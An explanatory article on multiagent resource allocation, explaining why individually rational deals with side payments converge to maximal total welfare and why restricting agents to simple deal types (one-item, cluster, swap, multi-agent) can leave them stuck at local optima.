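# Can sequences of simple deals between agents reach an optimal allocation?

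## Agents, deals and socially optimal allocations

Multiagent resource allocation is the study of how to distribute items among agents, which may be people, firms or computer programs, when each has its own preferences over what it gets. One way is to let the agents trade what they already hold through a sequence of deals, with nobody directing the whole process. The question is whether such a sequence ends in the allocation that is best for the group when agents accept each deal only because it suits them at that moment. If the deals are simple, such as one item passing between two agents at a time, trading can stop at a poor allocation because every simple deal from there would make things worse. If agents can pay each other and a single deal can cover any number of agents and items, every sequence ends at the highest total welfare. Simple deals guarantee this only under certain restrictions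 on preferences, the best known being that each agent values a bundle at the sum of the values of its items.

### The model

The standard model comes from *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006). It has a finite set of at least two agents and a finite set of indivisible resources. An allocation A assigns each resource to exactly one agent, and A(i) is the bundle, possibly empty, that agent i holds. With n agents and m resources there are nᵐ allocations, since each resource can go to any of the n agents. Three agents can divide two resources in nine ways and twenty resources in about 3.5 billion.

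Each agent i also has a utility function uᵢ, which assigns a number to every possible bundle. The function can take any form, so a left shoe and a right shoe may be worthless apart and valuable together, and a second umbrella may add nothing to the first. With twenty resources, listing one agent's utilities in full can therefore take more than a million entries, as Endriss notes in his *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018). The model does assume that an agent's utility depends only on its own bundle, not on who gets the rest.

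The same model covers tasks. Suppose the items are deliveries that the agents have to make, and a set T of deliveries would cost agent i cᵢ(T). If we set uᵢ(T) = −cᵢ(T), the allocation with the highest sum of utilities is the one with the lowest total cost. A firm that takes on a delivery for a fee is then an agent that accepts an unwanted item together with some money. Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues (2006) point out in *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation* that tasks often constrain one another, as when one has to be finished before another can start, and that an assignment of bundles to agents does not capture these constraints.

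### Where the model came from

Work on allocating tasks came first. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how a network of processors can share out work without a central controller. A node with a task to hand out acts as its manager and announces the task to other nodes. Idle nodes suited to the work send bids, and the manager awards the contract to the bidder it ranks highest. Roles are not fixed, so a node that wins a contract can split the task and become the manager of the pieces. Smith tried the protocol on a simulated sensing network that mapped vehicle traffic. Processing nodes looked for a good spread of sensors, while each sensor node looked for a manager close by.

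Smith's nodes all worked towards a common end, and the protocol did not specify how a node should decide what to bid for and what to award. Sandholm (1993) based these decisions on marginal costs in a system called TRACONET, whose agents were the dispatch centres of transport companies. One centre estimates how much it would save by dropping a delivery from its routes, and another estimates how much its own costs would rise by adding it. If the rise is smaller than the saving, they sign a contract at a price between the two. Sandholm ran the system on a week of real delivery data from five centres in Finland, which belonged to two companies, and the contracts lowered transport costs considerably. The gains were not always steady, because centres that kept several bids open at once to save time sometimes had to honour an award that had become unprofitable after other contracts changed their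 routes.

TRACONET also revealed a problem that much of the later theory addresses. Dropping one of two deliveries to the same town may save almost nothing, because the truck still has to go there for the other, while dropping both saves the trip. Two centres that negotiate over single deliveries would never find that deal, so Sandholm let them bundle deliveries into one contract. In 1998 he sorted contracts into types and asked which types agents need to reach the cheapest allocation. Endriss and colleagues applied this classification to resources instead of tasks, and extended the analysis to trade without money and to other measures of welfare.

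### Deals and the rules for accepting them

Formally, a deal is a pair of different allocations (A, A′), where A is the allocation before the deal and A′ is the allocation after it. The agents involved are those whose bundles change. The table lists the types of deal, with Sandholm's name for each and an example.

| Type | Sandholm's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-item deal | O-contract | Ann passes a desk to Bob. |
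| Cluster deal | C-contract | Ann passes a desk and a lamp to Bob together. |
| Swap deal | S-contract | Ann passes a desk to Bob, and Bob passes a chair to Ann. |
| Multi-agent deal | M-contract | Ann passes a desk to Bob, Bob a chair to Carla, and Carla a lamp to Ann. |
| Unrestricted deal | OCSM-contract | Ann passes a desk and a lamp to Bob, while Bob passes a chair to Carla. |
| Bilateral deal | none | Ann passes a desk and a lamp to Bob, and Bob passes a chair to Ann. |

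The types of deal overlap. One-item, cluster and swap deals are all bilateral, since each has exactly two parties, but the bilateral deal in the table (two items against one) is none of those three. Every deal counts as an unrestricted deal, and the strongest positive result requires this broad category.

Agents need not accept every deal the protocol permits. Most of the theory assumes myopic agents, which judge a deal only by its immediate effect on them and ignore the trades it might open up or close off. Where money is available, they accept individually rational deals, meaning deals for which some side payments leave everyone involved strictly better off. Without money, a common rule is to accept cooperatively rational deals, which make nobody worse off and at least one agent better off. Both rules are what Endriss and colleagues call local, meaning that one can apply them knowing only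 the utilities, before and after the deal, of the agents involved. "Accept any deal that helps the poorest agent" is not local, because finding out who is poorest requires inspecting the whole society.

### What counts as optimal

Three measures matter most. The total welfare of an allocation is the sum of the agents' utilities, sw(A) = u₁(A) + … + uₙ(A). An allocation is Pareto optimal if no other allocation makes some agent better off without making another worse off. Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off agent, the smallest of u₁(A), …, uₙ(A). An example from Endriss and colleagues, with three agents and two resources, shows how much these measures can differ.

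| Bundle | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r₁ | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| r₂ | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| r₁ and r₂ | 8 | 17 | 7 |

Agent 2 values the two resources far more together than separately, so total welfare is highest, at 17, when agent 2 holds both. If agent 1 holds r₁ and agent 2 holds r₂, the utilities are 5, 2 and 0, and the total is only 7. This allocation is also Pareto optimal, because any change would leave agent 1 or agent 2 worse off. Seven of the nine possible allocations are Pareto optimal. In the other two, agent 3 holds r₁ and agent 1 or agent 2 holds r₂, and both holders would gain by swapping. An allocation with the highest total is always Pareto optimal, because otherwise some change would raise one agent's utility without lowering another's, and so raise the total. The converse is false, since the totals of the Pareto optimal allocations here range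 from 7 to 17.

Egalitarian welfare cannot distinguish between the allocations in this example. With two resources and three agents, someone always has nothing, so the measure is 0 for all nine allocations. It does distinguish between allocations in an example from Chevaleyre and colleagues with two agents and three items. Agent 1 values the items a, b and c at 18, 12 and 8, agent 2 values them at 15, 8 and 12, and each agent's utility is the sum of the values of the items it holds. Total utility is highest, at 42, when agent 1 has a and b and agent 2 has c, but this gives agent 1 a utility of 30 and agent 2 only 12. Moving b to agent 2 lowers the total to 38 but raises the worst-off agent's utility to 18, the highest possible.

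The right measure depends on the application. Endriss and colleagues contrast trading agents on the internet, which owe each other nothing and for which total profit is a sensible measure, with the joint owners of an observation satellite, who all helped pay for it and each expect a fair share of its time. Total and egalitarian welfare both require comparing different agents' utilities, whereas Pareto optimality requires only that each agent can rank its own bundles. This makes Pareto optimality easier to apply and, as the seven allocations above suggest, much easier to satisfy. Other fairness measures include envy-freeness, under which no agent would prefer another's bundle to its own.

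### Convergence and reachability

An allocation is stable if no permitted and acceptable deal remains. The claim that deals lead to an optimal allocation can mean either convergence or reachability. Convergence means that every sequence of acceptable deals, continued until it reaches a stable allocation, ends in an optimal one. Reachability is weaker and means that at least one sequence of acceptable deals leads to an optimal allocation.

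The table of utilities above shows the difference between reachability and convergence. Suppose agents can make only one-item deals, with side payments, and agent 1 starts with r₁ and agent 2 with r₂, for a total utility of 7. If agent 1 sells r₁ to agent 2, the seller loses 5 and the buyer gains 15, so a price of 10 suits both, and this one deal raises the total to its maximum of 17. But agent 2 could instead sell r₂ to agent 3, losing 2 while the buyer gains 6. That deal is also acceptable, and it brings the total to 11, where trading stops. Agent 1 would now want more than 5 for r₁, which is worth only 4 to agent 2 and only 1 to agent 3, which already has r₂. Agent 3 would want more than 6 for r₂, which nobody will pay. The optimum is therefore reachable from this starting point, but convergence to it is not guaranteed. If agent 1 starts with both resources, the optimum is not reachable,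 because the only acceptable one-item deal is to sell r₂ to agent 3, which leads to the same allocation where trading stops.

A multi-agent deal would let them leave this allocation, even though neither of the two sales in it would work alone. If agents 1 and 3 sell to agent 2 at the same time, they lose 5 and 6 while agent 2 gains 17, so agent 2 can pay them 7 and 8 and still benefit.

Convergence is much more useful than reachability to someone designing a system of trading agents. It means the agents can take any acceptable deal they find, in any order, and still reach an optimal allocation. If the optimum is only reachable, someone has to steer the agents onto the right path, which requires the coordinator that local trading was meant to avoid.

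Allocations and deals form a graph, with a point for each allocation and a line wherever a single deal leads from one to another. *Reachability of Fair Allocations via Sequential Exchanges* (Igarashi, Kamiyama and colleagues, 2023) studies this graph for swap deals. If any swap is allowed, a path connects every pair of allocations that match in how many items each agent holds. The paper then requires every allocation along the path to be nearly envy-free, meaning that removing one item from the envied bundle would end the envy. Under this condition, there may be no path between two acceptable allocations, even with only two agents, although unrestricted swaps would connect them.

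### Local deals or a central auction

Instead of agents negotiating deals, one party could decide the allocation. In a combinatorial auction, bidders name prices for bundles of items, and the auctioneer chooses the set of compatible bids that brings in the most money. This problem is nearly the same as finding an optimal allocation. Endriss (2004), in a talk also titled *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, matched a bidder's list of bids to an agent's utility function, revenue to total welfare, and the choice of winning bids to the search for an optimal allocation. One difference is that auctions usually let items go unassigned, whereas in the trading model every resource must belong to some agent.

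Auctions have advantages, including simple communication. Chevaleyre and colleagues noted in 2006 that algorithms for choosing the winning bids had begun to perform reasonably well in practice, while methods for distributed negotiation were less mature. An auctioneer can also set the payment rules so that honest bidding is in the bidders' interest. The basic trading model has no comparable way to encourage honesty, and assumes that agents will find and agree on a deal whenever a mutually beneficial one exists.

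An auction needs an auctioneer that has enough computing power and that all participants trust. Smith avoided any such centre for engineering reasons, since it becomes a bottleneck and everything stops if it fails. In a contract net, a manager can detect that a contractor has failed and announce the task again. Sandholm avoided a central planner because his transport problem was never fixed. Orders went out, new ones came in and the available vehicles changed between one contract and the next. Trading is also useful if it stops early, since each individually rational deal improves on the allocation before it. These points matter little for a one-off division among parties who accept the same auctioneer, where the auction looks like the better choice, but they matter much more when the situation keeps changing or no such auctioneer can be found.

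Trading does not make it easier to find an allocation with the highest total welfare. This problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An auctioneer faces this difficulty in one large computation. The *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* explain that trading agents face it in very long sequences of deals, or in single deals that involve many agents and many items.

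## Why individually rational deals with payments reach the highest total welfare

Sandholm proved in 1998 that when agents trade tasks and a deal can be of any size, any sequence of individually rational deals leads to the lowest total cost. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2003), in *On Optimal Outcomes of Negotiations over Resources*, restated the result for resources and gave a simple proof. The proof relies on the fact that a deal raises total welfare if and only if there are payments that satisfy everyone involved in it.

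### Payments and individual rationality

A deal with money consists of a move from allocation A to allocation A′ and a payment function p, which assigns a number p(i) to each agent i. If p(i) is positive, agent i pays that amount, and if it is negative, agent i receives money. The payments must add up to zero. The function records only each agent's net payment, not who pays whom.

The model also assumes that a unit of money is worth one unit of utility to everyone. An agent that has paid 4 for a bundle worth 10 is as well off as one that got a bundle worth 6 for free. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. Payments cancel out across agents, so they never change total welfare, which depends only on who holds what.

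A deal (A, A′) is individually rational if there is a payment function p such that

uᵢ(A′) − uᵢ(A) > p(i) for every agent i,

except that p(i) may be 0 for agents whose bundle does not change. In other words, everyone involved must pay less than it gains or receive more than it loses. An agent whose utility would fall from 8 to 5 accepts only if it receives more than 3. The exception is there because a bystander gains exactly 0, and without it every deal would have to include a gift to every bystander.

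This definition requires only that suitable payments exist, and the model leaves open how the agents settle on a particular price.

### The lemma and its payment rule

The lemma of Endriss and colleagues states that a deal (A, A′) is individually rational if and only if sw(A) < sw(A′).

To prove the first direction, suppose the deal is individually rational. Each agent involved gains more than it pays, and each bystander gains 0 and pays nothing or receives money. Total gains are therefore greater than total payments. The gains add up to sw(A′) − sw(A) and the payments to zero, so total welfare has risen.

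For the other direction, suppose the deal raises total welfare by G = sw(A′) − sw(A), and let n be the number of agents. We need payments that everyone will accept, and the following rule provides them:

p(i) = [uᵢ(A′) − uᵢ(A)] − G/n.

Each of the n agents pays its whole gain, or gets compensation for its whole loss, and then receives an equal share, G/n, of the total gain G. The payments add up to G − n × G/n = 0, as they must. Every agent gains G/n overall, which is positive, so the deal is individually rational.

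In the simplest example, agent 1 holds a single resource, which is worth 4 to agent 1 and 7 to agent 2. Passing it to agent 2 raises total welfare by 3, and splitting this gain equally gives each agent 1.5. Agent 2 therefore pays agent 1 5.5, which is 1.5 less than the resource is worth to agent 2 and 1.5 more than it is worth to agent 1. Any other price between 4 and 7 would also leave both better off.

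The rule also gives the prices of 7 and 8 in the earlier example with three agents, where agents 1 and 3 sell to agent 2 at the same time. The deal raises the total by 6, so each agent's share is 2, and the sellers receive 5 + 2 and 6 + 2.

The lemma also rules out some deals that would help the worst-off agent. *How Equitable is Rational Negotiation?* (Estivie, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2006) describes a deal that would lower agent 1's utility from 5 to 2 and raise agent 2's from 1 to 3. The lowest utility would rise from 1 to 2, but agent 1 would want more than 3 in compensation and agent 2 would pay less than 2, so they cannot agree on a price. Agents that trade this way may pass up deals that would make the outcome more equal, but the deals they make raise total welfare. Endriss and colleagues therefore regard total welfare as an appropriate measure for a society of such agents.

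A rule that applies only to the agents in a deal is enough to raise total welfare. Agents outside the deal keep their bundles, so their utilities stay the same and the change in total welfare is the sum of the changes for the agents involved.

### From the lemma to the optimum

The convergence theorem states that any sequence of individually rational deals eventually ends in an allocation with the highest total welfare.

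The first step of the proof is to show that trading must end. Each deal raises total welfare, so the agents can never return to an earlier allocation. There are only nᵐ ways to allocate m resources among n agents, so a sequence can contain at most nᵐ − 1 deals.

If an allocation A does not have the highest total welfare, some other allocation A′ has a higher total. Any pair of different allocations counts as a deal, so the agents can move directly from A to A′. Because this move raises total welfare, the lemma guarantees that some payments make it acceptable to everyone involved. Trading can therefore end only at an allocation with the highest total. If several allocations tie, the agents may end at any of them.

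### Is the theorem trivial?

Endriss and colleagues point out that the theorem covers any sequence of deals, so the agents can still reach the optimum later, whatever they agree on early. They admit that the result may seem "almost trivial", since one unrestricted deal could take the agents from any starting point straight to the optimum, and that finding the right deal can be very hard.

In the three-agent example, one-item deals can no longer reach the optimum once agent 2 has sold r₂ to agent 3. With unrestricted deals, the optimum is still reachable after that sale because agents 1 and 3 can jointly sell to agent 2. The agents do not need to foresee where a deal will lead, or backtrack and try a different order. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Maudet add in *Distributed Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* that jumping to the optimum in one deal would require all the agents to coordinate, whereas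 the theorem also covers agents that make whatever local deals benefit them at the time.

This reply is convincing about the order of deals but less so about their size. The agents may run out of small deals before they reach the optimum, and then they need a large one. The theorem guarantees that such a deal exists, but the agents still have to find it and coordinate to carry it out.

Every deal raises total welfare, so trading is worthwhile even if it stops early. This may matter more in practice than the guarantee about the final allocation. The proof assumes that the items and the utilities stay fixed. In a changing problem such as Sandholm's, the agents may never reach a final allocation, but each deal still raises total welfare when they make it.

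### Who gains from the deals

The theorem determines the final total but not how the agents share it, which depends partly on prices. In the example with one resource, a price of 4.10 gives almost the whole gain of 3 to the buyer, while a price of 6.90 gives almost all of it to the seller. Agents can divide the gain from a deal in any positive proportions, and the payments still add up to zero. For instance, a price of 5 gives the buyer two thirds of the gain.

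Estivie and colleagues compare two simple ways to set the payments. Under a local split, the agents involved in a deal share its gain equally. Under a global split, all agents share the gain equally, including those not involved in the deal. The proof of the lemma uses the global split. Estivie and colleagues consider the local split a reasonable approximation of what agents would agree on in a real negotiation.

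Under a local split, the order of the deals also affects who profits. An example from Chevaleyre and colleagues has three agents and four items, a, b, c and d. Agent 1 values a and b at 5 each, and c and d at nothing. Agent 3 values c and d at 5 each, and a and b at nothing. Agent 2 values each item at 4, and all four together at 18. At the start agent 1 holds d, agent 2 holds b and c, and agent 3 holds a, for a total of 8. The total is highest, at 20, when agent 1 has a and b and agent 3 has c and d. The table shows each agent's gain, including payments, on three routes to this optimum if the participants share the gain from each deal equally.

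| Route | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents move to the optimum in one deal. | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Agents 1 and 2 swap d for b, agent 2 sells c and d to agent 3, and agent 3 sells a to agent 1. | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Agents 1 and 3 swap d for a, agent 2 sells b to agent 1, and agent 2 sells c to agent 3. | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

The gains add up to 12 on every route, but agent 2's share ranges from 1 to 4. Agent 2 gains least when agents 1 and 3 begin by swapping d for a, because that swap creates 10 of the 12 units of gain and agent 2 has no part in it. Under a global split, each agent would gain 4 on all three routes. Estivie and colleagues show that, in general, a global split gives each agent the rise in total welfare divided by the number of agents, whatever the order of the deals. Any inequality at the start therefore remains unchanged.

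Estivie and colleagues also simulated one-item deals to see how the worst-off agent fares under a local split. When agents traded 15 resources that could be worth more together than apart, going from two agents to three reduced the worst-off agent's final utility by 65%, while average utility fell by only about a third. The local and global splits are the same for two agents, but with three, an agent that makes few deals can fall behind the others. Results were more equal in simulations with five agents and additive utilities, where a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. The worst-off agent then reached about 70% of an equal share of the highest possible total with 60 resources, and 83% with 150.

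### What the theorem assumes

Every agent must have enough money for any deal that would raise total welfare. If the buyer in the example with one resource has only 3 units of money, it cannot pay the more than 4 units that the seller requires, so the resource stays with the seller, who values it less. Endriss and colleagues estimate that an agent may need almost as much money as the difference between its utility at the optimum and at the start.

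That estimate fits a direct move to the optimum, but an indirect route can require more money. In the three-agent example, agent 3 may hold nothing at the start and holds nothing at the optimum, yet it may buy r₂ for more than 2 along the way. For a related model with no negative utilities, Gomes and Jehiel (2004) state in *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions* that it is always enough for each agent to have at least as much money as the highest total welfare of any allocation. This is also enough here, because an agent's net payments up to any point never exceed the rise in its utility from the bundles it holds.

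Whether it is reasonable to assume that agents have unlimited money depends on the application. Endriss and colleagues argued in 2003 that the assumption may be justifiable when friendly agents reallocate tasks and use money mainly to keep accounts. They found it questionable when agents reallocate resources, because money is itself a resource and there is no reason to treat it alone as unlimited. Sandholm also allowed infinite costs for tasks that an agent cannot carry out, so no finite budget is certain to be enough in that case.

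The agents must also keep trading as long as an improving deal remains. This requires them to find such a deal, which can be difficult, and accept it instead of holding out for a better one. Private information can hinder this, as Endriss and colleagues acknowledge. If the buyer in the one-resource example pretends the resource is worth only 4.5 and the seller pretends it is worth 6, they may miss a deal that would benefit both.

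The lemma also relies on the model's assumption that each agent's utility depends only on its own bundle, which the *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* call the absence of externalities. Without it, a gain for the agents involved need not be a gain for society. Suppose two firms trade a patent and together gain 3, but a competitor loses 5 as a result. Both firms are happy with the deal, but total welfare falls by 2.

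Gomes and Jehiel find that externalities also matter when agents look ahead. The agents in their model can pay each other but cannot sign long-term contracts. If they are patient and care only about their own holdings, they eventually reach an allocation with the highest total welfare and stay there. With externalities, they may move between allocations forever or settle at an inefficient one. One reason is that a group can profit by moving to an allocation that harms an outsider and then charging the outsider for moving back.

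Finally, the rules must allow deals involving any number of agents and items. The proof relies on a direct move from any non-optimal allocation to a better one. This move may involve every agent and every item, which simpler types of deal do not allow.

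## Why limiting deals to simple ones can block the optimum

An example from Endriss and colleagues shows how restricting agents to one-item deals can prevent any trade. Two agents value two resources as follows.

| Bundle | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| r₁ | 2 | 3 |
| r₂ | 3 | 3 |
| r₁ and r₂ | 7 | 8 |

Agent 1 holds both resources at the start, so total welfare is 7. It would be 8 if agent 2 held both. But if agent 1 sells only r₁, it loses 4, because r₂ alone is worth 3 to it, and agent 2 gains only 3. If it sells only r₂, it loses 5 and agent 2 again gains 3. No price makes either sale acceptable to both agents. A cluster deal for both resources works because agent 1 loses 7 and agent 2 gains 8. At a price of 7.50, each is 0.50 better off.

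Both agents value the pair at more than the sum of its items' separate values, which is only 5 for agent 1 and 6 for agent 2. Splitting the pair therefore reduces value, but agents that trade one item at a time have to split it before they can reach the optimum.

### Local optima

Sandholm analysed such cases with what he called a task allocation graph, in which the points are allocations and the edges are permitted deals. When agents trade with payments, a deal is individually rational exactly when it raises total welfare. Agents therefore get stuck at a local optimum, an allocation from which no permitted deal raises total welfare, even if other allocations in the graph have higher welfare.

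With one-item deals, the graph for the example is a square, with the starting point (height 7) and the optimum (height 8) at opposite corners. One path between them passes through height 6, where agent 1 has r₂ and agent 2 has r₁, and the other passes through height 5, where agent 1 has r₁ and agent 2 has r₂. Both paths start by going down, so myopic agents take neither. Allowing cluster deals adds a diagonal line that connects the starting point directly to the optimum.

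One-item deals can always reach the optimum, since each item can go directly from its current holder to the agent that should end up with it, in at most one deal per item. But there may be no sequence of one-item deals in which every deal is individually rational. Dunne (2005), in *Extremal Behaviour in Multiagent Contract Negotiation*, restates Sandholm's result that one-item deals can bring about any reallocation, though individually rational ones cannot bring about every reallocation that would raise total welfare.

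Swap deals never change how many items each agent holds, so they cannot reach an optimum in which any agent holds more or fewer items than at the start, even if the agents accept every swap. Cluster deals are impossible when no agent holds more than one item.

### Why agents refuse a temporary loss

The two agents in the example could reach the optimum with one-item deals if one of them accepted a loss at first. Suppose agent 2 pays 4.20 for r₁, which is worth only 3 to it on its own. Agent 2 is now 1.20 worse off, but r₂ would raise its utility by 5 and is worth only 3 to agent 1, so a second sale is possible. Agent 2 gains overall only if it pays less than 3.80 for r₂, but agent 1 knows how much r₂ is worth to agent 2 and can hold out for nearly 5.

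Agent 1 could also offer to buy r₁ back for 3.50, and a myopic agent 2 would accept because r₁ alone is worth only 3 to it. This would restore the original allocation, and agent 2 would have lost 0.70 to agent 1.

Dunne argues that refusing a temporary loss can be sensible because an agent may doubt that the others will ever propose the later deals that would make up for it. Dunne compares the agent to someone who receives a chain letter asking for $10 for each of five strangers and promising much more money later. Few people would call it overcautious to throw the letter away. An agent with limited computing power may also refuse a loss because it can't look far enough ahead to see that an item will become useful after many further deals.

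Although simple deals can get stuck like this, the main reason not to always allow unrestricted ones is that there are far more of them to consider. Dunne notes that with n agents and m resources, there are only (n − 1)m one-item deals from any allocation, because each resource can go to any of the n − 1 agents that do not hold it. With three agents and twenty resources, that makes 40 one-item deals, compared with about 3.5 billion unrestricted deals. Sandholm therefore asked whether combining a few simple types of deal might be enough.

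### What each simple type of deal adds

Sandholm showed that each of the four simple types (one-item, cluster, swap and multi-agent deals) can escape local optima that the other three cannot. This is easiest to see in cases so small that most types of deal are impossible.

When there are two agents and one resource, and the agent without it values it more, only a one-item deal can reach the optimum. Cluster and swap deals require a second item, and multi-agent deals require a third agent.

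The example with values of 7 and 8 does the same for cluster deals. One-item deals lower total welfare, agent 2 has nothing to swap, and there is again no third agent.

Sandholm's example for swaps has two agents and two tasks, and a swap cuts the total cost from 4 to 2. Suppose two couriers have one load each. Each can deliver its own load at a cost of 2 and the other's at a cost of 1, but delivering both would cost 5, because a courier's van holds only one load and it would have to hire a second van. Passing one load to the other courier would raise the total from 4 to 5, whereas swapping the loads lowers it to 2. A cluster deal is impossible because neither courier has two loads to pass on.

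This example depends on the extra cost of a second load. If a courier could deliver both loads for 3, the sum of their separate costs, passing one load across would lower the total from 4 to 3, and passing the other back would lower it to 2. The couriers would have completed the swap through two one-item deals, each individually rational.

In Sandholm's example supporting multi-agent deals, a deal among three agents can cut the total cost from 6 to 3. Moving any single task to another agent would raise the total to 12, and any swap between two agents would raise it to 8. The following costs produce these totals if each agent starts with the task that shares its number and any two tasks together cost an agent 10.

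| Task | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| t₂ | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| t₃ | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Each agent prefers one neighbour's task, but that neighbour does not want the agent's task in return. If agents 1 and 2 swap, agent 1's cost falls to 1, but agent 2's rises to 5 and agent 3's stays at 2, for a total of 8. A one-item deal leaves one agent with two tasks, at a cost of 10, and another with its original task, at a cost of 2. Only a rotation among all three gives each agent the task it can do for 1.

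### When all four types fail

Each type of deal adds lines to the graph, so permitting all four removes many local optima. Sandholm also showed that some can remain. The agents may need to exchange one item for two, which none of the four types allows.

Suppose Ann has a piano, and Bea has a violin and a bow. Ann plays only the violin, which requires the bow. Bea plays both instruments. Each has a utility of 1 if she can play something and 0 if she cannot. At the start only Bea can play, so the total utility is 1. With two agents and three items there are eight allocations, so seven deals are possible from the start.

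| Deal | Type | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ann passes the piano to Bea. | one-item | 1 |
| Bea passes the violin to Ann. | one-item | 0 |
| Bea passes the bow to Ann. | one-item | 0 |
| Bea passes the violin and the bow to Ann. | cluster | 1 |
| Ann and Bea exchange the piano for the violin. | swap | 1 |
| Ann and Bea exchange the piano for the bow. | swap | 1 |
| Ann and Bea exchange the piano for the violin and the bow. | none of the four | 2 |

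Money does not help with the first six deals. If Bea sells the violin and the bow together, for example, she loses 1 and Ann gains 1, so no price leaves both strictly better off. Only the exchange of one item for two raises the total.

### The necessity theorem

No list of permitted deals that leaves out larger deals can guarantee the optimum for all preferences, even if a designer adds two-for-one exchanges, then two-for-two exchanges, and so on. Sandholm stated a theorem to this effect in 1998, and Endriss and colleagues corrected and strengthened it in 2006.

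The theorem applies to every deal that does not split into two deals among separate groups of agents. Endriss and colleagues call a deal that does split "independently decomposable". In their example, agent 1 passes resource r₁ to agent 2 while agent 3 passes resource r₂ to agent 4, which counts as one deal but consists of two unrelated transfers.

Agents never need such a deal. Its effect on total welfare is the sum of the effects of its two parts, so if the deal raises total welfare, at least one part does too. If moving r₁ adds 3 and moving r₂ adds 2, the agents can make the two transfers separately. If moving r₂ instead subtracts 1, moving only r₁ gives a higher total.

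The theorem applies to every deal (A, A′) that does not split, whatever the agents and resources. For each such deal, there are utility functions and a starting allocation such that every sequence of individually rational deals that reaches the highest total welfare includes that deal.

The proof works by choosing utilities so that A′ is the best allocation and no other allocation is better than A. If the agents start at A, the deal from A to A′ is the only one that leads to a better allocation.

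To construct these utilities, pick one agent j whose bundle changes in the deal. Every agent, including j, assigns a utility of 1 to the bundle it holds in A′. Every agent except j also assigns a utility of 1 to the bundle it holds in A. All other bundles have a utility of 0. In symbols,

uᵢ(R) = 1 if R = A′(i), or if R = A(i) and i ≠ j,

uᵢ(R) = 0 otherwise.

With n agents, total welfare at A′ is n, the highest possible, because everyone has a utility of 1. At A it is n − 1, because everyone except j has a utility of 1.

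Any third allocation B has a total utility of at most n − 1. A higher total would require every agent to have a utility of 1, and so to hold either its old bundle from A or its new bundle from A′. The agents could then carry out the deal in two stages. Those with new bundles in B would change theirs in the move from A to B, and the rest in the move from B to A′. No agent would take part in both stages, which contradicts our assumption that the deal cannot be split. So at least one agent in B must hold neither its old nor its new bundle and have a utility of 0.

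The chosen deal is thus the only deal from A that raises total welfare, and so the only individually rational one. If the rules forbid it, the agents cannot trade at all.

Ann and Bea's preferences are almost the same as those in the proof, with Ann as agent j. Ann wants only her new bundle, the violin and the bow, while Bea is equally happy with her old bundle and her new one. The only difference is that extra items don't lower Ann's or Bea's utility, whereas in the proof they reduce an agent's utility to 0.

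### What the theorem means for the rules of trade

Suppose a designer limits deals to ten agents. Eleven agents could stand in a ring, each with one item that the next agent wants. If they all pass their items on at once, the deal cannot be split into deals among separate groups, because each agent's new item comes from its neighbour. By the theorem, there are preferences for which this deal is indispensable. The same reasoning applies to any other limit on the number of agents and, with larger bundles, to any limit on the number of items. Endriss (2013) concludes in *Distributed Fair Division* that a protocol can guarantee the highest total welfare only if it allows deals that involve any number of agents and goods.

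In the cases that the proof constructs, agents cannot reach the optimum without the forbidden deal, so the restriction rules out reachability as well as convergence. More time, more computing power or a coordinator who chose the order of the deals would not help.

Complicated deals can be necessary even when agents have simple preferences. The utilities in the proof take only the values 0 and 1, so each agent divides bundles into good and bad ones. Endriss and colleagues call such preferences dichotomous and regard them as in some sense the simplest class.

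The theorem also holds for monotonic utilities, under which an extra item never makes an agent worse off. To prove this, each agent's utility for a bundle is set to the number of items in it, plus a bonus ε, between 0 and 1, if the bundle had a utility of 1 before. An extra item adds 1 to an agent's utility and loses it at most the bonus, so utilities are monotonic. With m items in total, the item counts always add up to m, so total welfare varies only with the bonuses. It is m + nε at A′, m + (n − 1)ε at A, and at most m + (n − 1)ε at any other allocation.

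The bonus in this version can be as small as we like. Without it, every item would be worth 1 to everyone, and all allocations would be equally good. One-item deals are therefore enough when preferences are exactly additive, but a complicated deal can be necessary even when they are extremely close to additive.

### The correction

In their 2003 paper, Endriss and colleagues wrongly claimed that every deal can be indispensable, including those that split. Sandholm had made the same mistake in 1998, and Endriss and colleagues acknowledged both errors in a 2006 footnote.

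The four-agent example shows where the 2003 proof goes wrong. Each agent values both its old and new bundles at 2, except that agent j values its old bundle at 1. All other bundles are worth 0. If agent 1 plays the role of j, total welfare is 7 before the two transfers and 8 after them. Moving only r₁ also gives a total of 8, because agent 1 then has its new bundle, which is empty, and the other three each hold a bundle they value at 2. The agents can therefore reach the optimum with a one-item deal. This contradicts the proof's claim that every allocation other than those before and after the two transfers has a total below 7.

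The correction makes little difference to designers. A deal can split in two only if it involves at least four agents, because each part needs at least two. The theorem therefore still covers every deal between two or three agents, as well as many larger ones such as the ring.

For deals that do not split, the utilities from 2003 give a slightly stronger result. Total welfare is 2n − 1 at the start and at most 2n − 2 in any allocation other than the two the chosen deal connects, so agents would need that deal even if they also accepted deals that leave total welfare unchanged. If Ann and Bea accepted such deals, however, they could manage without a two-for-one exchange. Bea could sell Ann the violin and the bow for exactly 1, and Ann could then sell Bea the piano.

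### How common are such cases?

The theorem shows that agents sometimes need complicated deals, not that they often do. The proof starts with a deal and tailors the preferences to it, so different deals may require different preferences. In the *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, Endriss writes that such deals are necessary "in some cases", for some combinations of utilities and starting allocation. Finding out how often these combinations occur would require evidence about real agents' preferences.

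Some of the constructed preferences are also rather odd. In the version with utilities of 0 and 1, an agent that receives one item more than it wants may lose all its utility. The monotonic version is more natural, but the agents lose only ε by stopping at A. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much welfare agents typically lose when their deals are restricted. The loss can be far larger than ε. In the earlier three-agent example, one-item trading stopped at a welfare of 11 when 17 was possible.

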